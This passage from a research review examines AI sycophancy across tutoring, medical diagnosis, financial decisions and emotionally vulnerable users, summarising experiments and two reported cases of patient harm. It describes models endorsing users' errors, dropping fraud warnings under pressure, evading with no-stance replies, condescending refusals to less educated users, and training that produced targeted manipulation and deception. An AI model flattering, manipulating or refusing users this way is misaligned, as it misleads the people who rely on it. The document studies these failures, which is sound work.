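This works if d is a fair sample of the world. A sycophantic assistant instead picks examples that suit the user's guess. Suppose a user gives a 60% chance to "even numbers rising by two" and 40% to "any even numbers", and the assistant offers 8-10-12. If that example is ten times as likely under the narrow rule as under the broad one, the user's confidence in the narrow rule rises to 94%. A random example such as 2-8-14 would have ruled out the narrow rule. Batista and Griffiths show that such sycophantic examples make each user surer of their initial guess but, averaged over many users, bring them no closer to the truth.

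Knowledge would matter because an expert's first guess is more often right than a novice's, so an assistant's agreement more often strengthens a true belief. A novice also lacks the knowledge needed to check the reply. A student in Bo and colleagues' study said that wrong answers are easy to spot in a field you know well, but that this task didn't offer that advantage.

*AI as Equalizer or Amplifier?* (2025) argues that experts can use an assistant's deference to steer it towards better work, while novices steer it deeper into their own errors. This explanation is plausible, but the paper makes a conceptual case for it and does not test it. Batista and Griffiths had no expert group to compare with novices either, because no participant knew the rule in advance.

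### Students and the correction that teaches

A missed correction can harm a learner beyond the current task, because the same misconception returns in the next one. *Check My Work?* (2025) argues that this could widen gaps between students, because those who know more would benefit from the technology while those who know less would have their errors confirmed. The study tested models with simulated students who suggested wrong answers. Its results support the claim that AI tutors can be misled, although more capable models were less affected. It did not measure the harm to weaker students.

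Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, built a harder test for tutors. Their simulated students hold a misconception in one of six subjects and defend it when the tutor corrects them. Some cite their class notes, some ask not to be told they are wrong, and some use advanced jargon irrelevant to the lesson. A physics student might defend an error about everyday motion by invoking relativity. GPT-5.2 gave in more often to claimed authority and emotional appeals than to jargon, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was notably vulnerable to jargon. Newer models have since replaced both.

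Kasneci and Kasneci argue that learning needs "corrective friction", supportive feedback that exposes a misconception and corrects it. They acknowledge the objection that strong correction can make some learners give up. They answer that a tutor may be gentle and hedge, but fails when pressure makes it endorse or blur an error it should correct.

Experiments with real learners suggest that the form of the correction matters too, so an assistant can be candid about a mistake and still teach little. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) compared several kinds of feedback in an online lesson. In one version, an AI tutor responded to every error with questions meant to lead the learner to the right response. Learners resolved 64% of their errors this way, and the researchers, who had predicted no benefit, concluded that such a tutor can make practice effective. Explaining the correct answer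 did not reliably teach more than just showing it, even though learners rated explanations as more effective.

AI tutors can help school pupils when developers train them to teach. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial of one such tutor, run by Google and the maths platform Eedi with 165 pupils at five UK secondary schools. Pupils solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics after help from the AI tutor, compared with 60.7% after help from human tutors alone. The trial did not vary the AI tutor's sycophancy, so it cannot show how much of this success depended on candour.

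### Patients with a false belief

Lack of knowledge is more dangerous when the problem is medical. Joe Riley, a 75-year-old with chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, became convinced that he had a rare complication and that the recommended treatment would make it worse. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1426* records that he reportedly used Perplexity, an AI search service, to diagnose himself and allegedly delayed treatment for about a year. The Star's *He warned about the dangers of AI* (2026) quotes his doctor as writing that "the window of treatment may close the longer he postpones". His son asked two researchers whose study the AI had cited, and both contradicted the AI. Riley still refused treatment, and by the time he relented it was too late.

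In a second case, Bowen Wan, who had severe epilepsy, died after tapering her medication with ChatGPT's help. The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026) reports that her parents are suing OpenAI and say the chatbot misled her. Wan was also lonely and had lost her job, so her lack of medical knowledge was only one possible reason she was vulnerable. Neither case shows how often such advice goes wrong, but in both, correcting the advice later could not undo the harm.

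In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested how readily models adopt a patient's mistaken diagnosis. They gave nine models 1,391 medical cases written in the first person, and each model ranked its five most likely diagnoses. A simulated patient then insisted on a different condition over three turns without adding any new symptoms. On average, the models adopted the patient's false diagnosis as their leading one in 23.2% of conversations. The rate was 32.1% when the false diagnosis was close to the right one, and 43.0% when patients said they had a rare disease and that doctors had long dismissed them, which is true of some patients with rare diseases.

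The free-tier models of Claude and ChatGPT in October 2026 did much better. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the false diagnosis in 10.7% of the close cases and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. Both models almost never accepted an invented disease, while Gemma-3-27B, an older open model, did so half the time.

But these figures understate the problem, because models often switched to a third diagnosis that the patient had never mentioned. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of the close cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 29.5%. On questions adapted from medical licensing exams, both lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy under this pressure. When the patient expressed mild doubt without suggesting another diagnosis, models changed their leading diagnosis 65% of the time across all nine tested. A layperson who asks "are you sure?" to check an answer may therefore make it worse. The simulated patients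 used more clinical language than most real ones would, and the study did not measure what people did with the advice.

Models may flatter laypeople less than experts. In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) had users who claimed different roles challenge correct medical answers from five open models. The models gave in to 5.1% of challenges from laypeople, 8.2% from medical students and 9.0% from physicians. After adjustment for differences between questions and models, the odds of giving in were 2.62 times as high for physicians as for laypeople, and 2.19 times as high for medical students.

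This is evidence against the idea that novices always fare worse. On the raw rates, laypeople would be misled more often than physicians only if they were more than about 1.8 times as likely to believe the false reply. That is plausible, since *When helpfulness backfires* warns that patients may lack the knowledge to see that their own question is illogical. But Ping and colleagues measured only how the models replied, not whether users believed them. Medical students might be the most at risk, since the models defer to them nearly as much as to physicians and they know less, which makes the error harder for them to catch.

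In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026) showed 100 adults in Bangalore two chatbot conversations about each of three common illnesses. Half the participants had degrees, and half had no schooling beyond grade 12. One chatbot followed medical guidelines, and the other recommended what local patients often expect, such as antibiotics for a cold. Most participants preferred the expected treatment, though the study was not designed to test sycophancy.

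The participants judged written conversations in July 2024 and were not seeking treatment, so the result shows which advice they found more appealing and only suggests which they would follow. For another 100 people, the researchers added a short note to the guideline advice, explaining, for example, that antibiotics treat bacterial infections, not colds. Preferences shifted towards the guideline treatment in both education groups.

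## People making decisions about money

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, by the economists John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann, reports an experiment with 1,510 US adults in March 2026. Their chatbot favoured whatever people were inclined to do, but on average, talking to it moved people's choices away from that inclination. This is relevant to people who ask about money because they often have a plan already, and a flattering assistant might be expected to talk them further into it.

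### Thirty decisions with and without a chatbot

Each participant made ten decisions from a set of 30. Five of the 30 were about personal finance, such as splitting $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund, forecasting the stock market, or working out a tax bill. The others ranged from pricing a lottery ticket to sharing money with a stranger.

Participants first said which way they were leaning, for example towards keeping more in savings. They were then randomly assigned to go straight to their final choice, talk to an ordinary chatbot for about three minutes, or talk to a more sycophantic one. Both chatbots ran on GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced. Their instructions differed in one line, which told the sycophantic chatbot to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning".

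To measure sycophancy, the researchers listed 201 points someone might raise for or against the options, and had another model record which ones the chatbot mentioned. In one conversation about the $1,000, the chatbot told a participant who leaned towards savings that this made sense and that peace of mind is worth a lot. It also pointed out that a small share in the fund would leave room for growth, and suggested an 80/20 split. The participant put $200 in the fund.

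| | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Extra chance of raising a point if it supports the user's leaning | 29 percentage points | 59 percentage points |
| Share of points raised that support the leaning | 62% | 77% |
| Change in the gap between opposite-leaning users' choices | −0.22 | −0.03 (not significant) |

The last row is in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's choices vary. Without a chatbot, the two camps' average choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart. The ordinary chatbot closed about a fifth of that gap, and both camps moved by similar amounts. On questions with a correct answer, it also reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers who predicted the outcome, 82% had expected the chatbot to push the two camps further apart.

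People who used the more sycophantic chatbot made roughly the same choices they would have made without a chat. But it made them slightly more confident that their first leaning was right, which could matter if it stops them from seeking a second opinion.

The evidence on money alone is weaker. In the five financial decisions, the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.15 standard deviations, just short of statistical significance. The figure for the other decisions was 0.13, so there is no sign that money is different. Only one of the 30 decisions, how much to pay for two bags of coffee, showed even weak evidence of people moving further apart, and one such result in 30 could easily be chance.

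The experiment also differs from real financial advice in ways that probably make chatbot advice look safer. Most decisions carried a bonus of a few dollars at most. About 86% of conversations opened with a message the researchers had written, so few people began with their own hopes or circumstances. Where there is no correct answer, a smaller gap between two camps is not necessarily an improvement. A retiree who can't afford losses may have good reason to prefer savings, and would be worse off if a chatbot moved her towards the average level of risk.

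### How slanted advice can still inform

Conlon and Schwardmann explain the result with a model in which users expect some flattery and allow for it. The assistant has an honest view but shifts it towards what the user wants to hear. The user subtracts the shift they expect, then combines what is left with their own opinion. For two users who lean in opposite directions:

change in gap = w × [2 × (actual slant − expected slant) − original gap]

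Here w is the weight, from 0 to 1, that users give to the advice. Suppose Ana plans to put $700 of her $1,000 into the fund and Ben plans to put in $300, so they start $400 apart. The assistant honestly thinks both should put in $500. Ana and Ben each give equal weight to the advice and to their own plan, so w is 0.5.

| | Ana hears | Ben hears | Ana invests | Ben invests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
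| Slant of $100, which both expect | $600 | $400 | $600 | $400 | $200 |
| Slant of $300, but both expect $100 | $800 | $200 | $700 | $300 | $400 |
| Slant of $100, but both expect none | $600 | $400 | $650 | $350 | $300 |

In the first row, both users work out that the honest figure is $500 and move halfway towards it. The second row resembles the more sycophantic chatbot, whose flattery was greater than people were used to and cancelled the benefit of the advice. The third row describes naive users, who believe what the assistant tells them and so learn less from it.

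The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.10 standard deviations among people who used AI less than once a week, compared with 0.26 among people who used it at least weekly, a statistically significant difference. Infrequent users therefore gained less from the advice, but the chatbot did not push them further into their original plans, so they fit the third row only at first sight.

Naivety may not be the reason. If infrequent users failed to allow for flattery, the formula implies that they should also have done worse with the more sycophantic chatbot, by the same amount. But the two groups did almost equally well with it.

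Another explanation is that frequent users give the advice more weight, w. They rated the conversations considerably more useful. A higher w increases the benefit of the ordinary chatbot, but makes little difference when the two terms in the brackets cancel out, as they seem to have done with the more sycophantic one. The estimates are noisy, though, and another comparison suggests that experience helps people discount flattery. People who already asked AI for personal advice still moved closer together after talking to the more sycophantic chatbot, while others did not.

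### Why quarrels gave a different result

Conlon and Schwardmann's results differ less than they seem to from those of Cheng and colleagues' experiments on personal conflict, which had no group without advice. If Conlon and Schwardmann had compared only their two chatbots, they too would have concluded that flattery pushes people towards their own side, by about 0.18 standard deviations. Both studies find that extra flattery has an effect, but only Conlon and Schwardmann's had the no-chat group needed to show that an ordinary, moderately flattering chatbot may still be better than no advice.

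The subject probably matters as well. An assistant can provide facts about stock funds that many savers don't know, such as how far prices can fall in a year, but in a quarrel it usually has only the information the user chose to give it. In the 30 decisions, the two camps moved closer together when the chatbot stated more checkable facts and raised more opposing points, and its flattering tone mattered less than the balance of its arguments. These are correlations, but they suggest that flattery is less harmful when it comes with useful information.

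Conlon and Schwardmann also suggest that flattery may be more powerful where a person's identity is involved, but their own data are only weak evidence for this. The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.07 in moral decisions and 0.16 in the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

People also did not want more flattery than the ordinary chatbot gave them, and rated the more sycophantic one slightly less useful and less enjoyable. The earlier finding was that people prefer a flattering assistant to a disapproving one, and the two results are consistent if people like a moderate amount of agreement. The researchers sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6, and every model favoured the user's leaning on average. About three quarters did so less than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and the tendency showed no upward trend after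 2024.

### Warnings about fraud

An investor deceived by a fraud has the most to lose from an agreeable adviser. In *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection*, Powdthavee (2026) tested whether such an investor's enthusiasm stops an AI assistant from warning them. The seven models tested included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3, all since superseded.

In 3,360 conversations, a simulated investor described one of 12 investments. Three were ordinary regulated funds, and three were risky but legal, such as an unregulated lending platform in Southeast Asia. The other six were frauds or highly suspicious schemes, including a fund that claimed returns of 40% a year without a losing month. Half the investors asked for an honest assessment, and half said they were "already fairly keen". All then pressed their case in two more messages, for example by mentioning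 a friend who was happy with the returns. In April 2026, 1,201 US adults played the adviser in the same conversations.

| Share of advisers endorsing the investment at first | AI models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regulated funds | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| Risky but legal | 0.5% | 41.1% |
| Fraudulent or highly suspicious | 0% | 13–14% |

The models' first warnings about the suspect schemes were no weaker for keen investors, averaging 4.64 on a scale from 0 to 5, than for neutral ones, at 4.57. After the investor's second message, the models stopped warning altogether in at most 8% of conversations for any type of scheme, while between 16% and 26% of the human advisers reported that they had stopped. The human figures may be too high, because a model that read the advisers' messages found lower rates, but it excluded many replies that were too short or off topic.

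Some models did much worse than the average. GPT-4o mini's warnings fell by 2.33 points after the second message. In one conversation about a fund modelled on Bernard Madoff's fraud, which had supposedly earned 12% every year through two market crashes, GPT-4o mini dropped its warning and offered a checklist for going ahead. Warnings from GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 weakened a little, while those from Claude and Gemini became firmer.

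Gemini's first warnings about the risky but legal products were weaker than Claude's, averaging 1.93 compared with 3.60. Powdthavee treats this as poor judgement of risk rather than sycophancy, because it appeared before the investor had applied any pressure. Training a model to resist pressure would not correct that judgement.

Warnings also became stronger when the investor asked for a specific reason not to go ahead, and weaker when the investor spoke of strong feelings and asked what it would take for the assistant to support the decision. A company's hidden instructions can also weaken warnings. In a follow-up test of four models, an instruction to be encouraging and match the user's enthusiasm weakened the warnings by 0.44 points, though every reply still contained one.

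The models also declined to endorse the ordinary funds more than half the time, even though the study counted endorsement as the right answer. This caution could discourage a nervous saver from making a sensible choice, and Powdthavee warns that repeated false alarms may lead investors to ignore real warnings.

The zero in the table depends on what counts as an endorsement. GPT-4o, which scored the replies, did not count advice to verify the investment independently before proceeding. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored a sample of 250 replies under the same rules and found endorsements in 20%, compared with GPT-4o's 3.2%. The sample covered all types of investment and deliberately included many borderline replies, so 20% is not an estimate of how often models endorse fraud. But the gap between the two judges makes the exact zero doubtful. They agreed completely on whether a reply contained a warning,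 so the results on warnings are more reliable.

The human advisers were not professionals, though most scored well on a short test of financial knowledge. Those with higher scores were not significantly less likely to soften a warning under pressure. The study therefore supports asking a chatbot instead of a friend about a suspicious offer, but not instead of a licensed adviser. It also had no real investors, so it measures sycophancy in the models but can't show whether a person already attached to a scheme would heed the warning.

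### How far people act on financial advice

Two experiments help with this question, though neither measures sycophancy, because their assistants' advice did not depend on what the user wanted. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, studied 400 South Korean employees aged 35 to 55 who choose the investments in their own workplace pensions. In spring 2024, each divided a hypothetical pension among 11 products, with a bonus that depended on performance. They were then randomly assigned to see either an aggressive portfolio recommended by GPT-4 Turbo or a conservative one recommended by GPT-4o, and could revise their choice.

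About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried through to people's final portfolios. For example, if the aggressive portfolio put 50 percentage points more into risky products, the people who saw it would end up with about 18 points more. Most participants (81%) revised their portfolios, nearly all of them towards the recommendation and typically about halfway. Adding a short explanation made no detectable difference.

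The advice in Choi and colleagues' study changed how much risk people took but did not detectably improve their expected return per unit of risk. So an assistant that recommended riskier portfolios to people who already liked risk could plausibly lead them to take more. The study did not test this, and people may respond differently to advice that matches their preferences than to advice to change.

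People can also follow advice that arithmetic shows to be plainly wrong. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two providers of the same virtual index fund. One provider charged less for each purchase, and the other took a smaller share of the final value. For any given amount invested, one of the two was better however the market performed.

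Suppose provider A charges $1 per purchase and 4% of the final value, and provider B charges $3 and 2%. Ignoring market gains, someone who invests $50 at a time keeps $47.04 per purchase with A and $46.06 with B. Someone who invests $200 at a time keeps $191.04 with A and $193.06 with B. A is better for purchases below $99 and B for purchases above it, which is hard to see from the list of fees.

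A chatbot running on GPT-5 mini, an older model, promoted a provider that researchers had picked at random. Compared with no advice, the share of people choosing the better provider rose by 23.6 percentage points when the chatbot promoted it and fell by 29.3 points when the chatbot promoted the worse one. Ordinary people who earned a commission for promoting a provider were less persuasive than the chatbot in both cases.

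This was deliberate persuasion, so ordinary flattery would probably have a smaller effect. But the chatbot remained just as persuasive when the researchers told people that it came from a bank with a financial interest in their choice, which conflicts with the idea that users correct for bias. Users may be better at allowing for a familiar habit, such as agreeableness, than for a conflict of interest they have only just heard about. Greubel and colleagues also found that honest advice helped a great deal, so an assistant that merely goes along with a saver's poor choice deprives them of that help.

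### Assistants that adopt the user's assumptions

An assistant can also shape its answer to agree with what it has stored about its user. In *The Price of Agreement*, Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues (2026) gave eight models questions about company accounts, along with a user profile that pointed to a wrong answer. The researchers work at Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses. The models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, have since been superseded.

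On one set of questions, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 87% to 49%, Claude Opus 4.5's from 89% to 55%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 83% to 24%. Irrelevant profiles, such as one about a preference for brief answers, did little harm. Most models lost less accuracy when the user openly proposed a wrong answer than when the profile contained the misleading preference. GPT-5.2 lost none when the user did this. Fewer than half of any model's answers mentioned the profile's influence, so a reader would often have had no reason to suspect it.

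Only some of the behaviour that Zhao and colleagues call sycophancy is clearly sycophantic. In one profile, a senior analyst had reported AI assistants for calculating that the software company Palantir had grown by more than 18% a year, and insisted that the right figure was 15–17%. A model that lowers its figure to satisfy this analyst is being sycophantic. In another profile, the user's team uses a simplified formula to calculate how long Amazon takes to pay its suppliers. A model that uses the team's formula may be doing what the team wants, although it should mention the choice. The fall in accuracy includes both kinds of behaviour.

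The users in these profiles were professionals, so the harm could reach clients who never spoke to the assistant. When a second model removed the misleading details first, accuracy recovered somewhat, to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and 67% for GPT-5.2.

Poor advice can resemble flattery even when the assistant hasn't adapted it to the user. Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann (2025) concluded in *Biased echoes*, published in *PLOS ONE*, that language models reinforce investment biases and make private investors' portfolios riskier. Conlon and Schwardmann cite it as evidence that models can give biased or unrepresentative advice. That problem is separate from sycophancy. An assistant that steered every user towards last year's best-performing shares would be giving biased advice even to users who had never wanted them. An investor who did want them would get the same answer and might take it as support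 for their own judgement.

### What human advisers owe their clients

The law does not let a professional adviser call an unsuitable investment suitable because the client is keen on it. In the United States, Regulation Best Interest requires brokers to act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend an investment, which includes considering the customer's finances, goals, experience and tolerance for risk. In the United Kingdom, an adviser who makes a personal recommendation must check that it is suitable, which includes asking about the client's knowledge and whether the client could bear the losses. The client may still go ahead against the advice.

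UK firms have further obligations under the Consumer Duty, which took effect in 2023 and requires them to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, already expects firms to pay attention to customers who are vulnerable, whether temporarily or long term, because of poor health, a recent event such as bereavement, little ability to withstand a financial shock, or low confidence with money.

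These duties fall on regulated financial firms, and they still apply when a bank's customers talk to a chatbot. The developer of a general assistant is usually not a regulated adviser, and whether a tailored answer about investments counts as regulated advice depends on the country and on what the assistant says. A general assistant may therefore give an answer that reads like a personal recommendation without asking about debts, dependants or savings. A person who acts on that answer will normally have weaker legal protection than an adviser's client.

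### Which money decisions are most exposed

Investors are probably best protected against obvious frauds, because the warning signs are well known and a model can recognise an impossible return without knowing anything about the investor. In Powdthavee's study, the models' first warnings were milder for subtler schemes, such as the Madoff-style fund. About 7% of these conversations lost their warning after the investor's second message, compared with fewer than 1% for the more obvious frauds. GPT-4o mini probably accounts for much of this difference, since its warnings weakened more as the frauds became subtler. Averaged across the models, the amount that warnings weakened under pressure did not rise steadily with subtlety.

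Ambiguity alone does not seem to make an assistant harmful. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the ordinary chatbot brought people closer together on questions of preference as well as on questions with a correct answer. The risk may be greater when a decision is both ambiguous and personal, such as whether to lend savings to a brother who is opening a restaurant. The assistant's only source on the business is the user, who may badly want to say yes, much as a user describing a quarrel gives only one side of it. This is an inference from the research on conflicts, since none of these experiments covered such a decision.

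Flattery is also riskier when a decision is hard to undo. A saver who puts too much into an ordinary index fund can usually sell some of it the next week, but one who joins a scheme that promises 40% a year and bars withdrawals for two years may find the money gone by the time they can take it out.

The size of a loss in dollars also understates the harm to people with little money. Losing $5,000 is a setback for someone with $500,000 but may mean missed rent for someone with $6,000. Flattery would harm the person with less money more even if it were equally likely to mislead both. Whether it is equally likely is unknown, because none of these studies compared people in debt, or people who had recently lost a job or a partner, with anyone else.

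## Users who say they are sad or lonely

In the experiments on personal conflict, researchers fixed how much the chatbot flattered users. Ordinary assistants' flattery is not fixed, so someone who mentions feeling lonely may get a softer judgment than someone who describes the same behaviour without mentioning their mood.

*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models for this between January and May 2026. They included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3, all of which newer models have since replaced.

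### The same post from a stranger and from the user

The researchers gave each model 200 posts from r/AmITheAsshole twice. They first asked about "the narrator's actions" in five wordings and took the majority verdict as the model's independent view. They then sent only the post, as if the user had written it. GPT-4.1 labelled whether each reply implied that the writer had acted wrongly. Comparing a model with itself avoids the dispute over whether Reddit readers set a fair standard.

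In one post, a juror recognised the defendant as someone who "used to be a huge jerk" in college. The juror didn't disclose this, pushed the rest of the jury during deliberations, and celebrated the 18-year sentence. When researchers asked a model about the juror as a third party, it called these actions highly unethical, a severe breach of duty and potentially illegal. When the juror was the user, it replied that disclosing the connection might have been beneficial and that jurors should be impartial. When the researchers added that the user had been feeling sad lately, it called the juror's satisfaction understandable and no longer mentioned impartiality.

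The table shows the three models with published rates for both directions of change. The last column is calculated from those rates.

| | Blamed the narrator | Share of that blame missing when the user was the writer | Blamed the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 27.7% | 68% |
| GPT-5 | 71.5% | 40.6% | 43.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 87.5% | 46.3% | 47.5% |

Of the seven models, Claude left out criticism least often and Llama most often. Changes in the other direction were rare. Llama blamed the user in only one of the 25 posts where it had cleared the narrator, so random variation can't explain the gap.

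The gap may still overstate sycophancy. The first prompt included a request for an evaluation and the second included no request, so a model may have left out its verdict partly because nobody had asked for one. The labels also grouped replies that gave no verdict with replies that cleared the user.

### Adding a mood

The test of mood is better controlled, because the model received the user's own post both times and only a line about the user's recent feelings changed. The share of critical judgments that the models withheld rose by an average of 12.9 percentage points when that line described the user as lonely, and by 10.3 points when it described the user as distressed.

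Joy added 7.8 points, more than half as much as loneliness did. The researchers did not test a neutral detail, such as the user recently taking up gardening, and any personal remark might soften a reply. The part of the effect specific to loneliness may therefore be closer to 5 points than 13.

The models also differed widely. Gemini withheld 17 to 25 points more criticism, depending on the mood. Claude and Llama changed least when the mood appeared in the hidden instructions, which resembles a memory stored by the app. But Claude changed more when users mentioned their mood in the conversation, and it then withheld 16.0 points more criticism from users who expressed distress.

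In the formula for expected harm, these results concern *a*, the chance that the model endorses a flawed plan. Suppose a model fails to criticise 35% of bad plans for most users and 48% for lonely ones, and users take the lack of criticism as approval. Lonely users' expected harm would then be over a third higher, even if they were no easier to persuade and had no more to lose.

### Silence instead of agreement

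Li and colleagues also used 400 posts from r/TrueUnpopularOpinion, where people share views they expect others to reject. For these posts, the labels were agreement, partial agreement, disagreement and no stance. Models that had disagreed with an anonymous author almost never switched to full agreement when the author was the user. They more often took no stance when the user was sad, lonely, distressed or angry.

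This is evasive sycophancy, and the effect could be large. When the user was distressed, the share of GPT-4o's disagreements that switched to taking no stance rose by 57.9 percentage points. That figure is based on only about 38 posts, because GPT-4o had rarely disagreed in the first place.

The evasive replies took several forms. When a user complained of hypocrisy between political groups, models said that online discussions can become heated. Gemini often restated the user's opinion and called the issue complex, DeepSeek talked about the user's feelings instead, and GPT-5 sometimes asked open-ended questions.

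A user could easily mistake such a reply for a balanced one, and a test that counts only agreement would also miss the problem. Negative moods generally made models less likely to move from partial to full agreement, so models might even score as less sycophantic towards sad users on such a test.

### Training a model to sound warmer

Many developers want their assistants to sound friendly, but this may make the assistants less reliable for sad users. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026). They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to show more empathy and validation while keeping the same content. They then trained five models, all now old, on the rewritten replies: GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama, Mistral-Small and Qwen-32b.

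The warm versions made more mistakes on all four sets of questions.

| Questions about | Rise in error rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Medicine | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |

The average rise was 7.4 points, below the 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the same title (2026) gives the example of the false belief that coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models reject it, but a warm one might call it fascinating that coughing "can sometimes provide relief".

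The researchers then added a sentence about the user to each question. When the user expressed sadness, the gap between the warm and original versions grew from 7.4 to 11.9 points. Anger and happiness made no significant difference. The gap shrank to 5.2 points when the user expressed deference or admiration towards the model. Remarks that the stakes were high or low did not change the average gap.

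The 11.9-point figure is the difference in errors between a warmer model and its ordinary version when both answer the same sad user. It does not mean that an ordinary model makes 11.9 points more errors when someone is sad. The evidence that sadness increases the effect of warmth on errors is that it widened the gap between the two versions by 4.5 points.

Some of these errors were on questions where the user had expressed no opinion, so not all of them are sycophancy. To measure sycophancy, the researchers added a wrong belief to the questions, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The warm versions' error rate was then 11 percentage points higher than the originals', and the gap was 12.1 points when the user also expressed an emotion.

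### Whether warmth caused the errors

Training a model on anything new can damage it, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations for the rise in errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model scored lower on general knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average rise in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

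In the most informative check, models were trained on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, neutral style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. Instructing a model to be warm also reduced accuracy, but less consistently than training it to be warm.

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue that one control was missing. They trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on conversations from the same public collection, either in their original wording or rewritten to be warm. Both versions harmed performance. On questions about common misconceptions, for example, Llama's accuracy fell from 74% to 65% with either version. The researchers conclude that much of the harm came from training on conversations that differed from the test questions.

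The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Ibrahim and colleagues ran the cold comparison only on their three largest models, while Shi and colleagues trained only small models and used about ten times as many conversations. Small models may lose more from any retraining. The case against warmth is therefore stronger for larger models, which are closer to the ones most people use.

Shi and colleagues' results are less informative about sycophancy. The three models gave the sycophantic answer in over 93% of test cases before any training, so there was little room for warmth to make them worse.

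They also added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to factual questions, and sycophancy fell slightly. The sycophancy test made the model choose between fixed answers, so it could not evade, which may explain the apparent conflict with Li and colleagues. But the remarks worsened medical reasoning in five of six model versions. Accuracy in the original Llama fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes pointed people to crisis services instead of answering.

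A user's mood may matter less for factual questions than for social ones. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) found that emotional openings usually changed accuracy only slightly, though the effects varied more on tasks that involve social reasoning. There is more reason to protect a user's feelings when they describe a quarrel or confess something than when they ask a trivia question.

### Depressive symptoms in real conversations

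Chat logs from real users show a weaker pattern than the experiments. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) compares the ChatGPT histories of 766 adults with their answers to a questionnaire about recent symptoms of depression. Replies to the 195 people with at least moderate symptoms scored higher on uncritical agreement (1.58 compared with 1.42), but the overall sycophancy scores were almost the same (3.86 and 3.83).

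The difference in agreement did not persist after the researchers adjusted for the topic, the model, the date and the users' characteristics. They conclude that ChatGPT is generally not more sycophantic towards people with more symptoms. Those people sought support more often, in 11.3% of the conversations checked for this, compared with 5.3% for the others.

Adjusting for topic can hide a difference in how much uncritical agreement users hear. Suppose ChatGPT agrees too readily in any conversation about loneliness, whoever starts it. Someone who has many such conversations would hear more uncritical agreement than other people. This difference would appear in the unadjusted results but not in the adjusted ones, which compare how the model treats users on the same topic.

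The study also can't show whether telling a model about one's mood matters, because many of these people may never have done so. GPT-4o mini assigned the sycophancy scores, which the researchers describe as exploratory and unvalidated.

### Education, language and other traits

Other facts about a user can also change a model's answers, but studies of these effects often measure accuracy instead of sycophancy. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put short user biographies before multiple-choice questions. They tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3-8B, all long since superseded.

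On questions about common misconceptions, all three models were less accurate for users with little education and for those who were not native English speakers. Claude refused to answer almost 11% of questions from users in both groups, compared with 3.6% when it was given no user biography. The researchers found condescending or mocking language, including imitations of broken English, in 43.7% of refusals to less educated users.

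Withholding an answer from some users while giving it to others is unequal treatment and a failure of candour. It is not sycophancy in this report's sense, because the users had expressed no belief for the model to endorse. The biographies were partly caricatures written by a language model, which may have exaggerated the effect.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) measured sycophancy and found no significant link between agreement and the user's gender or political views. Memory profiles and past conversations often increased sycophancy. Ping and colleagues' medical study, described earlier, found that models gave in to physicians more often than to laypeople. So sycophancy does not simply rise with social disadvantage. Models may be more likely to refuse less educated users or answer them wrongly, and more likely to agree with experts' errors.

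Mentioning a mental health condition does not always change a model's behaviour. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) added such a disclosure to a user's biography before giving AI agents harmless tasks, and found no statistically reliable effect beyond that of the biography alone. The agents were carrying out tasks, so they had little opportunity to flatter.

### Training that targets susceptible users

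None of these developers is known to have trained a model to judge lonely people more gently than other users. An older experiment shows how training on approval could teach a model to treat susceptible users differently without anyone intending it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small open models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

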